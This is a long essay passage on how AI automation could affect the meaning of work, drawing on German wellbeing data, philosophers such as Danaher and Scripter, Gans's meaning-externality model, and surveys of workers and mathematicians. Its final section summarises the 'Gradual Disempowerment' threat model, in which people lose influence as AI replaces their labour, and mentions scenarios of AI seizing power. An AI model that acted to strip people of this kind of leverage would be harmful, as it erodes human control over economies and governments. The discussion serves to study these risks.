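Retirement also ends the search for a job. According to the VoxEU summary, a typical man gains about 0.3 points, or nearly 0.7 if he had been actively looking for work, so relief from searching may matter as much as relief from the norm. Relief from searching can't be the whole explanation, because men who weren't looking gained too.

Fryer's model offers another explanation. A pension is permanent, and a retired person no longer has to wonder whether a job will turn up. People who retire therefore regain some control over the future just as they escape the norm, and the German data can't separate the two effects. Hetschko and colleagues come close to this explanation when they write that "it is hope that keeps them unhappy". The distinction may not matter much in a society that no longer needs most people's labour, since a guaranteed income for life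 could provide the same certainty.

German rules obliged many unemployed people on means-tested benefits to take a pension as soon as they qualified, so it is less likely that the gain arose because people chose to retire when their lives were improving anyway. In later checks, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found an even larger gain among people whose retirement was outside their control.

The results are harder to explain for the 258 people who had still been in work three years before they retired. Their average satisfaction was 6.31 in that last year of work, 6.25 while they were unemployed and 6.61 after they retired. Escaping the norm could explain why their satisfaction recovered, but it can't easily explain why it rose above its level in that last year of work. Perhaps they already feared for their jobs at the first interview, or were glad that their working lives were over.

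In 2011 the researchers called the broken norm "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment, because satisfaction recovered fully at retirement while structure and social contact stayed the same. But they didn't measure structure or contact, and a new retiree may find it easier to see old friends once he no longer has to explain why he isn't working. Status is also one of Jahoda's five functions, so she could accept that retirement restores it. The evidence supports the researchers' weaker claim from 2014, that lost identity explains the harm "at least to some extent".

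### How the days feel

If unemployment harms people by leaving their days empty, those days should feel worse than the days of people in work. To test this for *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day* (2009), Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and around Magdeburg in 2008. Each person listed everything they had done the day before, with times, and rated how strongly they had felt four pleasant and four unpleasant emotions during each activity. An activity's score is its average pleasant rating minus its average unpleasant rating, and a day's score is the average of its activity scores, weighted by the time spent on each.

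The unemployed people rated their lives at 4.6 out of 10 and the employees rated theirs at 7.1. Yet the average score for the day was 4.24 for the unemployed and 4.23 for the employees.

Two effects cancelled each other out. Unemployed people enjoyed almost everything less than employees did, including meals and television, which lowered their score by 0.45. Knabe and colleagues call this the saddening effect. But unemployed people didn't have to go to work, which employees rated among the least pleasant parts of the day, and this difference in how they spent their time raised their score by 0.46. On Sundays, when most employees were also free, they felt clearly better than unemployed people (5.58 against 4.68).

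Their days also had more structure than those in Marienthal. Unemployed people got up an hour later than employees but listed nearly as many activities, 11.9 compared with 12.6. They spent 1 hour 42 minutes socialising, about twice as long as employees, though employees also see people at work. Looking for a job was by far their worst activity, which fits the relief job-seekers felt when they retired.

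These interviews capture a single day, and only about 15% of the unemployed people the researchers approached took part, so the most dejected may be missing. But Hoang and Knabe found a similar pattern in British diaries, with unemployed people enjoying their days more, on average, than employed people did.

The contrast fits the work norm well, because people judge their whole lives against a standard that they may not think about from moment to moment. It doesn't prove that the standard is only a convention, because the eight emotions didn't include feeling useful. A person can enjoy an afternoon and still be right to think that nobody needed what they did.

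### If not working were ordinary

This view predicts that in a society where most adults had no job, a jobless forty-year-old with a secure income would feel much as a German pensioner does. If the saddening effect disappeared and the extra free time remained, her daily score might be about 4.7, based on the German figures, compared with 4.2 for employees now. This estimate is rough, since people may enjoy free time partly because it is scarce. Researchers have found that unemployment hurts less where more people are unemployed.

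On this view, a job guarantee would seem like a mistake, except as a stopgap. It would pay people and spare them the shame of unemployment, but it would also preserve the idea that a respectable adult has a job, and so prolong the harm to anyone who couldn't or wouldn't take one.

The harm would be worst during the transition. Agents could replace workers faster than people revise their beliefs about who deserves respect, and the first to lose their jobs would still be judged by whether they had one, with no prospect of getting another. That norm might also survive among a minority who still had well-paid work and looked down on everyone else.

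The German retirees' experience doesn't show how young people would fare without work. The retirees needed at least fifteen years of pension insurance to draw the early pension for unemployed people. Their neighbours may have excused them from working because they had already done their share, but a twenty-five-year-old whom nobody has ever hired wouldn't have that excuse.

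## The view that people could live well without work

A twenty-five-year-old who has never had a job might have a secure income and neighbours who think no less of her, and still not know what to do with the next sixty years. The psychologists' evidence can't settle whether she would find something to do, because it comes from societies where most adults work. The argument that she could comes mainly from philosophers and, before them, an economist writing at the start of the Depression.

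### Keynes and the problem of leisure

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, predicted that people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off within a century. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they can satisfy only by getting ahead of others. He thought relative needs might have no limit, but that people could meet their absolute needs fairly soon and would then turn to other things. Humanity would face what he called its permanent problem of how to use its freedom to live "wisely and agreeably and well".

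Keynes dreaded the transition. Ordinary people would have to give up, within a few decades, habits bred into them over countless generations, and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown. His evidence, which was thin and rather snobbish, was the bored wives of prosperous men and the idle rich, most of whom he thought had made a mess of their leisure. He had in mind rich people with an independent income but "no associations or duties or ties", and Jahoda's team soon came to a similar conclusion about Marienthal. As a stopgap he proposed sharing the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

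Keynes was hopeful about the long run. He mocked the "purposive" man, who cares more about the distant results of his actions than about their quality, and so always puts off enjoyment. He thought people who no longer needed to live like that could learn to enjoy things directly.

Keynes's forecast of leisure was badly wrong, as Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* points out, and Americans in private-sector jobs still average more than 34 hours a week. Part of the reason may be relative needs, which people satisfy only by having more than others. But people who could afford to stop but choose to keep working differ from people whom nobody will hire, so the failed forecast doesn't show that people who can't find work would live badly.

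### Danaher's case against work

John Danaher, a law lecturer in Galway who writes about the philosophy of technology, thinks people should welcome the end of work. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) defines work as anything people do for pay or in the hope of pay, so raising a child doesn't count. Danaher accepts that many people like their jobs, but he argues that work is "structurally bad". Each person may be right to take a job, but when everybody does, most people end up worse off. Employers gain arbitrary power over their staff, jobs become less secure, pay becomes more unequal, and people spend much of their free time keeping themselves employable. He thinks technology is making all of this worse, for example by making workers easier to watch.

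These are equally good reasons to reform work, so Danaher also needs to show that life without work would be better. He argues that people who had a fair share of the wealth that machines produce could do what they most wanted. The Berlin interviews give him some support, since employees rated working among the least pleasant parts of their day.

He sometimes makes a stronger claim. His summary of his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019) describes work as bad for most people "in ways that they don't always appreciate". That claim is harder to defend because it requires him to know better than contented workers what is good for them.

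Danaher also sees a problem that more optimistic writers miss. Machines capable of replacing most workers would take over not only the jobs people dislike but also scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, or help so much that the human contribution hardly mattered. People might then lose both work and their best alternatives to it.

People could try to keep up with machines by merging with them. Danaher considers this "Cyborg Utopia" at length and rejects it. The technology might not arrive in time, and if it did, it might make people employable again and return them to the working life he wants them to escape. He prefers that people stop competing with machines. Machines would produce goods, make discoveries and relieve suffering, while people devoted themselves to family, friends and games.

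### A utopia of games

The idea of a life spent on games comes from the philosopher Bernard Suits. The hero of his dialogue *The Grasshopper*, first published in 1978, is the idle insect of Aesop's fable. Suits (2014) defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, wants to get a ball into a hole. Carrying it there would be easy, but the rules forbid it, and the golfer accepts the rules because without them there would be no golf.

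Suits then imagined a society with no scarcity of any kind, whether of goods, knowledge or sex. He thought that even art, love and friendship would disappear there, and that games would be the only activity worth doing. Games, in his view, give people a reason to make an effort when nothing requires it. Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia* recounts his example of a man who builds a house by hand. In Utopia the man could have a house without building it, so his carpentry has become a game.

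Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, found a contradiction in Suits's view that people in Utopia would play games. Suits held that the rules of a game must make players less efficient, and he defined efficiency as using as little as possible of a limited resource. But no resource is limited in Utopia. A machine there could put a golf ball in the hole instantly, but a golfer who uses a club instead wastes nothing scarce, so golf in Utopia is not a game by Suits's definition.

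Suits later suggested that games create their own scarcity, as poker does by limiting players to one pack of cards. Erspamer and Ridge reply that this doesn't help, because the limit applies only to people trying to win at poker. Since cheats don't really win, they argue, the rules don't rule out any quicker way of winning.

They favour a revision by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who says that players accept the rules because they value the difficulty. A hole-in-one is difficult for a person even if a machine could do it easily. This change makes Suits's utopia at least coherent, though Suits gave little idea of what games could hold people's interest for a lifetime. His defenders answer that inventing new games could be part of the play.

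Danaher adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that the players know the result serves no larger purpose, though the skills, friendships and disappointments are still real. He thinks such a life could be good mainly because of the example of craftspeople. A chess master or a cabinetmaker can spend decades learning to do something superbly, but the need to make money tends to spoil this by rewarding quick, cheap work. Machines already make tables more efficiently than carpenters do, so a carpenter who no longer had to sell tables would be free to make them properly.

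Danaher offers two further arguments. The first draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who ranked free and creative action among other people above the labour of staying alive. He relies little on this argument because many people reject her ranking. The second is that idleness may be good in itself, since an idle person is not living by other people's demands.

Danaher's chapter begins with the hikikomori, the roughly half a million young Japanese who have withdrawn into their homes. He thinks they are partly right to refuse economic pressure, but he recommends a sociable life. We can't tell from his arguments whether people would choose that life over withdrawal, because that is a question about behaviour.

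### When effort itself is unnecessary

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers more than the loss of jobs. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) describes Bostrom and Danaher as philosophers who ask how people could live meaningfully once they no longer needed to work or do many of the other things that give life meaning.

Much of what people do in their free time is partly a means to something else. Someone may run to stay healthy, study Italian to talk to her in-laws, and garden to have a nice garden. If a treatment kept her healthy, a device translated perfectly and a robot did the weeding, she would lose a reason for doing each of these, even though none of them is a job. More money and free time would not give her those reasons back.

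She could still run because she loves running, and Suits's account of games applies here. People seem more willing than one might expect to choose difficulty when an easy alternative exists. They climb mountains that have cable cars, and they still play chess although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s.

Other activities would survive because it matters who does them. A machine might write a better letter of condolence, but a widow wants to hear from her friend. Suits was therefore probably wrong to think that friendship would disappear once scarcity ended.

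According to Scripter, Bostrom also considers the possibility that people might never reach this condition because new desires, ambitious social projects or competition for status could keep them working indefinitely.

### The argument in steps

The optimists' argument about meaning can be set out like this:

1. Apart from pay, a job makes life meaningful through the goods it brings, such as becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, belonging to a community and gaining recognition.
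2. None of these goods depends on being paid for what one does.
3. People with a secure income and no job would be able to get them elsewhere.
4. If people get the same goods elsewhere, their lives are no less meaningful than before.
5. So losing work need not make people's lives less meaningful.

Scripter, a philosopher in Hong Kong who rejects the argument, calls it the "Other Sources" objection to worries about automation. Danaher's stronger version, which Scripter calls "Better Sources", adds that life outside work is free of work's bad features.

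The claim that these goods don't depend on pay is hard to dispute. Danaher's *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work* (2016) had already pointed out that people find all four in hobbies and voluntary activities. Jahoda's followers would object to the third premise, because they think most people need outside pressure to seek these goods.

Even if all the premises are true, they show only that people could still have meaningful lives after losing their jobs, not that most would.

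### Meaning that people can't move

Scripter accepts that the link between work and meaning could have been different and may one day disappear. But he argues that the optimists are wrong about both society and the individual in the period before then, when many people have lost their jobs to AI and many others are still employed.

Society limits which activities can be meaningful. Scripter cites business school professors Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf, who point out that a job gives people access to an organisation through which they can accomplish things. A hospital pharmacist who loses her job may want to go on helping patients but can't do much for them without the hospital.

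Scripter's more original point is that a particular person may be unable to draw on other sources of meaning, even though they exist. He calls this the accessibility problem. Meaning is "thick", in his terms, when it depends on a person's history. The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "ground projects" for the undertakings that give someone a reason to go on living, and people build these up over years. A lorry driver who loves life on the road has arranged his habits and his idea of himself around it. If self-driving lorries replaced him, he might not care about another activity, even one that offered as much skill, company and respect.

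He adds two terms for losses that AI could cause. A "meaning whack" is the sudden loss of a source of meaning, and a "meaning wipe" is the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or an occupation. The driver could suffer both at once. He would have little time to adapt, and he couldn't move to a similar job at another firm because no firm would employ drivers.

This is a good objection to the fourth premise, because two lives can contain equal amounts of skill and recognition while only one contains anything the person cares about. But Scripter argues mostly from examples, which don't show how often this happens. The German survey of retirement gives some reason to think that many people cope, since those who went straight from a job into retirement were about as satisfied with their lives afterwards as before. However, they had expected to retire, their friends were retiring too,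 and a person can be satisfied with a life that has become less meaningful.

The objection also applies to a driver who quickly finds a different job, since he has lost the same way of life. It therefore supports slowing automation, which Scripter favours, more than it supports preserving paid work for ever. It hardly applies to people who have never worked, because they have no career to grieve for.

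### Work as a shared ideal

People who have never worked might still suffer if everyone around them lost a shared idea of a successful life. Scripter discusses an argument of this kind by Santiago Mejia, who says that Western societies organise themselves around the goal of paid work. Children study to prepare for it, it divides the week, and old age begins when people leave it. Even people without jobs mostly accept that having one is a mark of a good life.

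Mejia compares the end of work with what happened to the Crow, a Native American people whose way of life centred on hunting buffalo and fighting neighbouring tribes. After they moved to a reservation, they could do neither, and they lost their understanding of what it meant to be brave or successful. By analogy, a person who took up pottery after work disappeared could become very good at it, but nobody would be sure this counted as doing well in life.

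The comparison is imperfect, because the Crow also lost much of their freedom to outside powers, which would have been enough to cause despair. Scripter finds a different gap in Mejia's account, which describes the crisis as one in which people can no longer make sense of their lives. A sociologist who loses her job to AI may understand exactly what has happened and be no less miserable. Scripter thinks his account of personal projects fills this gap by connecting a culture's crisis to an individual's loss.

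Cultures have managed without admiring paid work. Susskind notes that Plato would have denied artisans citizenship in his ideal state, and that ancient Thebes barred people from office until they had kept out of trade for ten years. He suggests that work now gives people meaning largely because they spend so much of their time on it, and that they might find meaning in whatever replaced it. Mejia objects that spending time on something doesn't by itself make it meaningful, since people also spend much of their time asleep.

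The Greek example gives the optimists only limited support, because citizens who despised trade still had a city to govern and defend. They replaced one useful role with another that they thought nobler, rather than devoting themselves to activities they considered trivial.

### Being needed

A person can choose a game, become excellent at it and make friends through it, and still know that nothing outside it would go wrong if she stopped. Danaher himself defines a game as serving no larger purpose. This matters because the feeling of being useful had the strongest correlation with mental health of the six benefits in the meta-analysis by Paul and colleagues. Even the cabinetmaker may depend on feeling useful, since many people who make chairs want others to use them.

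Danaher replies that there are many kinds of good life, and that a life with less usefulness might have more friendship or freedom. He also argues that people may have a duty to step aside when machines do a job better. If self-driving cars are much safer, it would be wrong to insist on driving just because one enjoys it. The same reasoning applies to a doctor who treats patients less well than a machine does, since few people would want others to stay ill so that doctors could feel needed.

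This argument is convincing about what people should do, but it doesn't make the doctor feel any better. She can have lost something even if she is glad that her patients are well.

A more promising reply is that people can need a particular person. A string quartet cannot rehearse without its cellist, and the other three would not accept a recording because they want to play with her. Games and friendships can make people needed in this way, while many jobs don't, since an employer can usually replace a cashier within a week. But this requires friends, teammates or family who want the person there. A lonely person who now feels useful to strangers through his job would not become needed in this way just by having games to play.

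In *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, Knell and Rüther (2024) argue that life without paid work would lose some sources of meaning but could still be meaningful enough. They reject Danaher's proposal that games are the solution. Their middle position seems the safest conclusion from the philosophical arguments, as long as it is read as a claim about what is possible rather than a prediction.

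### Different people, different losses

Much of this disagreement comes from overlooking how much workers differ, and Susskind collects evidence of these differences. In American surveys, almost 70% of workers were either "not engaged" or "actively disengaged" at work, and only half got a sense of identity from their job. In Britain, almost 40% of people thought their work made no meaningful contribution to the world. Yet other studies have found people willing to work harder, or for less money, when they believe in what their organisation does. Susskind concludes that a job can be enough to give someone meaning but that people can also find meaning without one.

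He is careful about the quality of this evidence. Researchers often use unrepresentative samples, and they disagree about what "meaning" is.

Danaher's argument fits someone who finds her job pointless and already knows what she would do without it, such as sing in a choir, spend time with her family and finish building a boat. The things she cares about don't depend on an employer. Scripter's objection fits the half of American workers whose identity is closely tied to their jobs, especially those too old to start again easily.

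If the two American figures describe the same workforce, between nearly 20% and 50% of workers get a sense of identity from a job that doesn't engage them. These workers might be relieved to stop doing the work and still not know how to describe themselves to other people.

Disliking a job is also a poor guide to how well someone would live without it. A warehouse worker may hate his shifts but have his only regular conversations during them. He would count as disengaged in the surveys, and Danaher would count him among the people work harms, but he might lose more without the job than a colleague who loves it and has plenty of friends elsewhere.

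## The view that meaning can go before the job does

People can lose much of what a job gives them without losing the job. An AI agent might take over the part of the work that someone is good at and leave her to check the results. Even if the agent does none of her work, knowing that it could might spoil the job for her. If this kind of harm is common, working life could get worse for years while employment stayed steady, and hiring and layoff figures would not show the decline.

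The South Korean Go player Lee Sedol lost four games out of five to a computer program in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even the top-ranked player could no longer be the best. No machine had taken his place in professional tournaments, which were still contests between people.

### How a machine can devalue a job it doesn't do

The economist Gans (2026) models this kind of loss in *Replaceable but Employed*. He assumes that, besides pay, workers value producing something useful and knowing that the result depends on them. Once a machine can do the task, the work is still as useful, but the result depends less on the worker, even if the employer never uses the machine.

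Suppose (all these numbers are invented) that a proofreader would want 200 euros a day for a job that meant nothing to her. Knowing that readers get clean books is worth 20 to her, and knowing that this depends on her is worth 40, so she will do the job for 140. A machine could do it equally well but costs 150 a day to run, so her publisher has no reason to buy it. Then the machine's developer demonstrates it in public. The proofreader now knows that the books would come out clean without her, and the 40 falls to 10. The least she will accept changes like this:

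$$\text{before: } 200 - 20 - 40 = 140 \qquad\qquad \text{after: } 200 - 20 - 10 = 170$$

The machine now costs less than she does, though it hasn't improved. The developer can add a fee of nearly 20 to the running cost and still undercut her. Since 140 was the least she would accept, she loses little more by leaving for other work. The publisher pays about 30 more than it used to and the developer gains about 20, so everyone together is 10 worse off.

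In this example all of the profit comes from the proofreader's loss of meaning, because nobody would have bought the machine while she was willing to work for 140. Gans argues that a developer may therefore gain by demonstrating a machine publicly before licensing it. He calls the harm a "meaning externality" because it falls on people outside the deal. The clearest case is publishers that never buy the machine. Their proofreaders have heard about it too, so either they or their employers bear the loss, and the developer pays for none of it.

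Wages may not adjust this smoothly. If the proofreader's contract already paid 145, she would bear the first 5 of the loss before she had any reason to leave, and the publisher would have to cover the rest to keep her. A worker with poor alternatives has more to lose by leaving and could end up bearing the whole loss.

The model also has the unpleasant implication that developers may prefer to automate a more meaningful job over a dull one, even when the meaningful job pays less. Suppose a dull job costs employers 165 whether or not a machine exists, and a machine that does it also costs 150 to run. The developer could charge at most 15 for that machine but up to 20 for the proofreading machine, even though proofreaders were originally cheaper to employ.

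All this depends on Gans's assumption of a drop from 40 to 10. Most employees already know that somebody else could do their job, and many take pride in it anyway. Being replaceable by a machine may be different, because a job that any of a thousand people could do still has to be done by one of them. But people may get used to it, as chess players seem to have done.

It is also unclear how many workers have this much to lose. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where he works. He classed a third of those with jobs as valuing the job for its own sake, and just over a quarter as working mainly for the money. Non-financial motives were about as common among manual workers as among office workers, and among the low-paid as among the well-paid, so professionals would not be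 the only ones at risk. Still, some people who value a job for its own sake may not care whether a machine could do it.

### Achievement gaps

Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm are more concerned with machines that employers do use. They argue that automation creates "achievement gaps", where people can no longer achieve things at work that they once could. In their view, the size of an achievement depends on the value of the result, how much the person did to cause it, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether she did it voluntarily. Automation can reduce all of these except the last.

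How much automation reduces people's achievements depends on what they are left to do. Someone who designs a car and has robots build it can still be proud of the car. Someone who maintains the robots has less reason to be proud of it, and a warehouse worker who follows a route planned by software has hardly any reason to be proud of the work. Even the person in charge has less to be proud of if the machine works out how to do the job, because she didn't come up with the best ideas.

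Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, accepts that achievement gaps will appear but sees no proof that people will have fewer achievements overall. To prove that, Danaher and Nyholm would have to show that automation removes more chances to achieve something than it creates. He describes two ways automation might create such chances.

In "achievement spread", a machine takes over one difficult step so that more people can reach the larger goal. A doctor in rural West Virginia who uses diagnostic software may no longer be able to take credit for spotting a rare cancer, but she saves patients she would otherwise have lost, which is the purpose of diagnosis. In an "achievement swap", the machine frees time for something else worth doing. One economist told Scripter that statistical software had freed his profession from onerous calculations to concentrate on the more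 enjoyable work of building models. Bank tellers likewise spent more time advising customers once cash machines dispensed the money.

An obvious objection to achievement spread is that a doctor who could cure people just by touching them would do a great deal of good, but none of it would be much of an achievement. Scripter agrees, but answers that diagnosis is only one of a doctor's tasks and that the others remain hard.

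His answer was fair when he wrote it in 2023, but it is weaker for agents that carry out a series of tasks. The economists switched from calculation to analysis, but Furman's estimate for the Council of Economic Advisers suggests that AI can now do much of the analysis too. People can keep switching only as long as there is another task that machines do badly.

Scripter's point about the warehouse holds up better. He says the worker has lost autonomy, since choosing a path between the shelves was never much of an achievement. A grander job title or a stronger team spirit would therefore not help the worker much, but a say in how the software directs him might.

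### The tasks AI can do and the tasks people would give up

Whether agents leave people with the better or the worse part of a job is partly a factual question. For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues asked 202 American workers to rate 171 computer-based tasks they knew well, using 33 questions about such things as how much freedom a task allowed and how happy it made them. They then had a language model, GPT-4o, rate 10,131 tasks as a worker in each occupation might. Using an index based on patents, they compared 3,179 tasks that AI could plausibly do or greatly speed up with 2,349 that were less exposed to it.

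The exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones on emotional awareness, face-to-face contact, building relationships and social connection. For example, an art director's first sketches of a layout are exposed, while counselling a student through personal problems is not. This is nearly the reverse of the usual promise that machines will do the routine work and leave people the interesting part.

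The differences may be small, since the researchers counted any difference above 0.1 points on a five-point scale. GPT-4o's ratings were off by about 1.1 points on average, only slightly more than the workers disagreed with one another. Random errors of that size mostly cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a consistent bias would not, and a language model might well overrate how happy creative tasks make people. When Ranjit and colleagues used only the workers' own ratings, the results held up for happiness and freedom but not for creativity. The study also concerns what AI could do, which may differ from what employers use it for.

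The same 202 workers would have chosen differently, with a stronger preference for handing over tasks that felt pointless. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) compared their 620 ratings of how pointless each task felt with how much they wanted AI to do it. The ratings used five questions based on the anthropologist David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs". When a task felt more pointless by one standard deviation, the wish to hand it over rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. Workers also thought that AI would need less of their help with such tasks.

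Feelings about tasks varied within a single job. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording vital signs much less so. She would probably have a better job if she could decide what to delegate. Ghia and colleagues point out that a task may feel pointless and still matter, as record-keeping often does, so having an agent do it could be better than dropping it.

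The two studies are compatible. Workers would like to give up their drudgery, and agents can do some of it, but agents can also do many of the tasks that people enjoy. Which tasks go to agents therefore depends largely on who decides. That is usually the employer, who has no direct reason to care which tasks the nurse likes.

Ranjit and colleagues suggest that software should let a worker mark a stage of the job she wants to do herself. This seems well worth doing, because she could keep doing that work. But she would still suffer the loss Gans describes, because she would know the software could finish the stage if she let it.

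People are also selective about what they would delegate to AI outside work. Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of various activities they would want an agent to do (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). Each person rated nine of 45 scenarios, one from each area of life, on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it).

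| Area of life | Average amount people would delegate | Would delegate all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% |
| Work | 1.96 | 11.1% |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 10.4% |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 10.0% |

People who worried that an agent would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate less, but the difference was modest. Each additional point of worry was associated with 0.08 points less delegation, while each additional point of trust in the agent was associated with 0.47 points more. People may therefore decide what to delegate mostly by whether they think the agent would do the job properly. They could give up activities that matter to them simply because the agent is reliable.

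Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that many people wanted to keep the final say. One wanted the agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". But people explicitly asked for this kind of control in only 8.8% of the usable written answers, while they asked the agent to carry out the task in 48%. Some people may have taken their control for granted or not thought about it.

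### What people fear and what they report

Most Americans expect AI to make work worse. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age*, a national survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center that Elon University published in October 2026, found that 62% of adults expect most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling. It also found that 65% agree that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful. People can agree with that second statement without expecting work to become less meaningful, so the 65% figure is less alarming than it looks.

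*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an earlier poll by the same centre, conducted in May, that had people choose between two statements. About 64% chose the statement that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 36% chose the statement that it will help them find greater purpose by freeing them from routine.

People are much more positive when they describe their own experience. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), 64% of 1,025 Americans said AI had been a good influence on them at work, and about 4% said it had been a bad one. Two thirds of the workers in the Elon survey were comfortable using AI in their jobs or would welcome it with more training. Among those who already used chatbots at work, 46% called improving their work a very important reason for doing so, compared with 22% for getting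 a raise or promotion.

People's fears concern a future in which AI does most tasks, but their experience so far comes mainly from tools that help with some of them. The fears could therefore be justified even if, as the optimistic reading has it, what people fear isn't happening to them now. AI may also be a good influence at work without making the work more meaningful, since someone may finish sooner and be less proud of the result.

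There are signs that work can lose its meaning before the job disappears. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 39% of chatbot users said using one sometimes felt like cheating. Wheeler and colleagues cite earlier research in which people felt less ownership of text that AI had written for them, and young professionals felt they had accomplished less when ChatGPT took away the challenge. None of the surveys here tracked the same workers before and after agents arrived, so they can't show how often a job loses its meaning or whether the feeling lasts.

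### The young mathematicians

Mathematicians offer the closest thing to a natural test of this view, because AI very quickly learned to do the most admired part of their work while they still had their jobs. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) collected answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Almost 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics in the previous couple of months. Nearly all of them had answered before OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems on 6 October.

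Brandenberger and colleagues warn against treating the survey as rigorous science. They distributed it through colleagues and mailing lists, and people upset about AI may have been more likely to answer. The 70% figure also combines loss of meaning with fear for the future. Several respondents expected universities to spend less on mathematicians, and one noted that AI costs far less than a postdoc. Someone who leaves for that reason is leaving because of the job market and may still love the subject.

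The written comments are more useful for telling the two kinds of loss apart. One person worried that papers from before AI were now "cheapened", because a model could probably produce many of them from a single prompt. Those papers were as correct and useful as ever, and the hours that went into them had not changed. The only change was that somebody could now get the same result without the author, which is the loss in Gans's model. Another person had published proofs that AI had found, and called the papers "good for my CV, but I am not proud of them", which closely describes an achievement gap. These comments show that both kinds of loss occur among people who still have their jobs, but not how common they are.

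Many respondents used AI anyway. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), a Chinese press report on the survey, more than half of those who used AI for research did not enjoy using it, and over three quarters of respondents had lost motivation. Of those with a subscription, 62% paid for it themselves. DeepTech attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind in publishing. If so, each person has a good reason to use AI, but many would be happier if nobody did. Danaher sees the same kind of trap in paid work generally.

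### Attempting more

Some of their senior colleagues enjoy using AI. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls it a "fantastic tool" for him personally. He has used it to prove new theorems, write software, prepare his teaching notes and get through administration. On this view, the mathematician is like the rural doctor: AI lets her do things she couldn't do before, so she achieves more.

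Ordinary jobs provide evidence for this too. Ranjit and colleagues cite research on customer support in which workers with generative AI were about 14% more productive on average, and less experienced workers resolved about 35% more problems an hour. That looks like Scripter's achievement spread, at least if the workers felt the solutions were theirs.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that AI will change what mathematicians do without making them obsolete. They want the profession to care less about who proved a theorem first and more about understanding, judgement and explaining ideas. Mathematicians still have plenty to understand. For example, the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines of code, and DeepTech reported that people had yet to make sense of it.

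This would be an achievement swap for a whole profession. It would suit people who went into mathematics to understand it, but would suit others less well. One respondent to the survey expected the human role to shrink from solving and explaining to explaining alone, and another would rather leave than do the "maximum AI" version of the subject. Explaining may not stay a human task for long, either.

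Baker says that AI is a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career". He made his name before AI arrived, and he can give it a tedious calculation without losing anything he needs. A younger mathematician in the survey got a first paper, and a mentor for the rest of the doctorate, because an older student wanted someone to do a simple but tedious calculation that AI could easily do now.

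## The view that lost influence is the greater danger

People have influence over employers and governments because both need their work. Some writers fear that people will lose this influence once AI does the work. The loss might be hard to notice, because incomes and daily life could improve while it happened.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this fear. In its scenario, people could lose their influence without any machine seeking power, even if each machine does exactly what its owner asked. Most stories of AI catastrophe instead have machines seizing power suddenly.

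### Systems that need people

The argument starts by claiming that economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems serving them partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the systems also depend on human labour and thought, so a system that treats people badly enough stops working. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the deliberate acts, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

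In their example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all want to earn money, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. Nobody in the chain has to care about her. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, so most of the economy produces things that people choose to buy, largely with their wages.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need helped push states towards more inclusive institutions. Even a dictator depends on police officers to obey him, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

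Culture has a crude safeguard against ruinous ideologies, because one that ruined everyone who believed in it would eventually run out of believers. If AI systems could write, spread and act on ideas, such an ideology might persist without human believers.

AI weakens both kinds of control. A strike achieves little when machines can do the strikers' jobs, and people without wages have less to spend. AI would also act on existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. For example, media companies already profit from content that people find hard to stop watching, and AI could find human weaknesses faster than today's recommendation software does.

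Kulveit and colleagues argue that damage can spread between the economy, government and culture through the same connections that might let a healthy government rein in a drifting economy, or a healthy culture rein in a drifting government. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both the law and public attitudes, and companies that grow rich from AI could do the same to remove limits on AI. Remedies can also create new weaknesses. For example, state support for everyone who has lost a wage leaves people without economic leverage over the state while giving it leverage over them.

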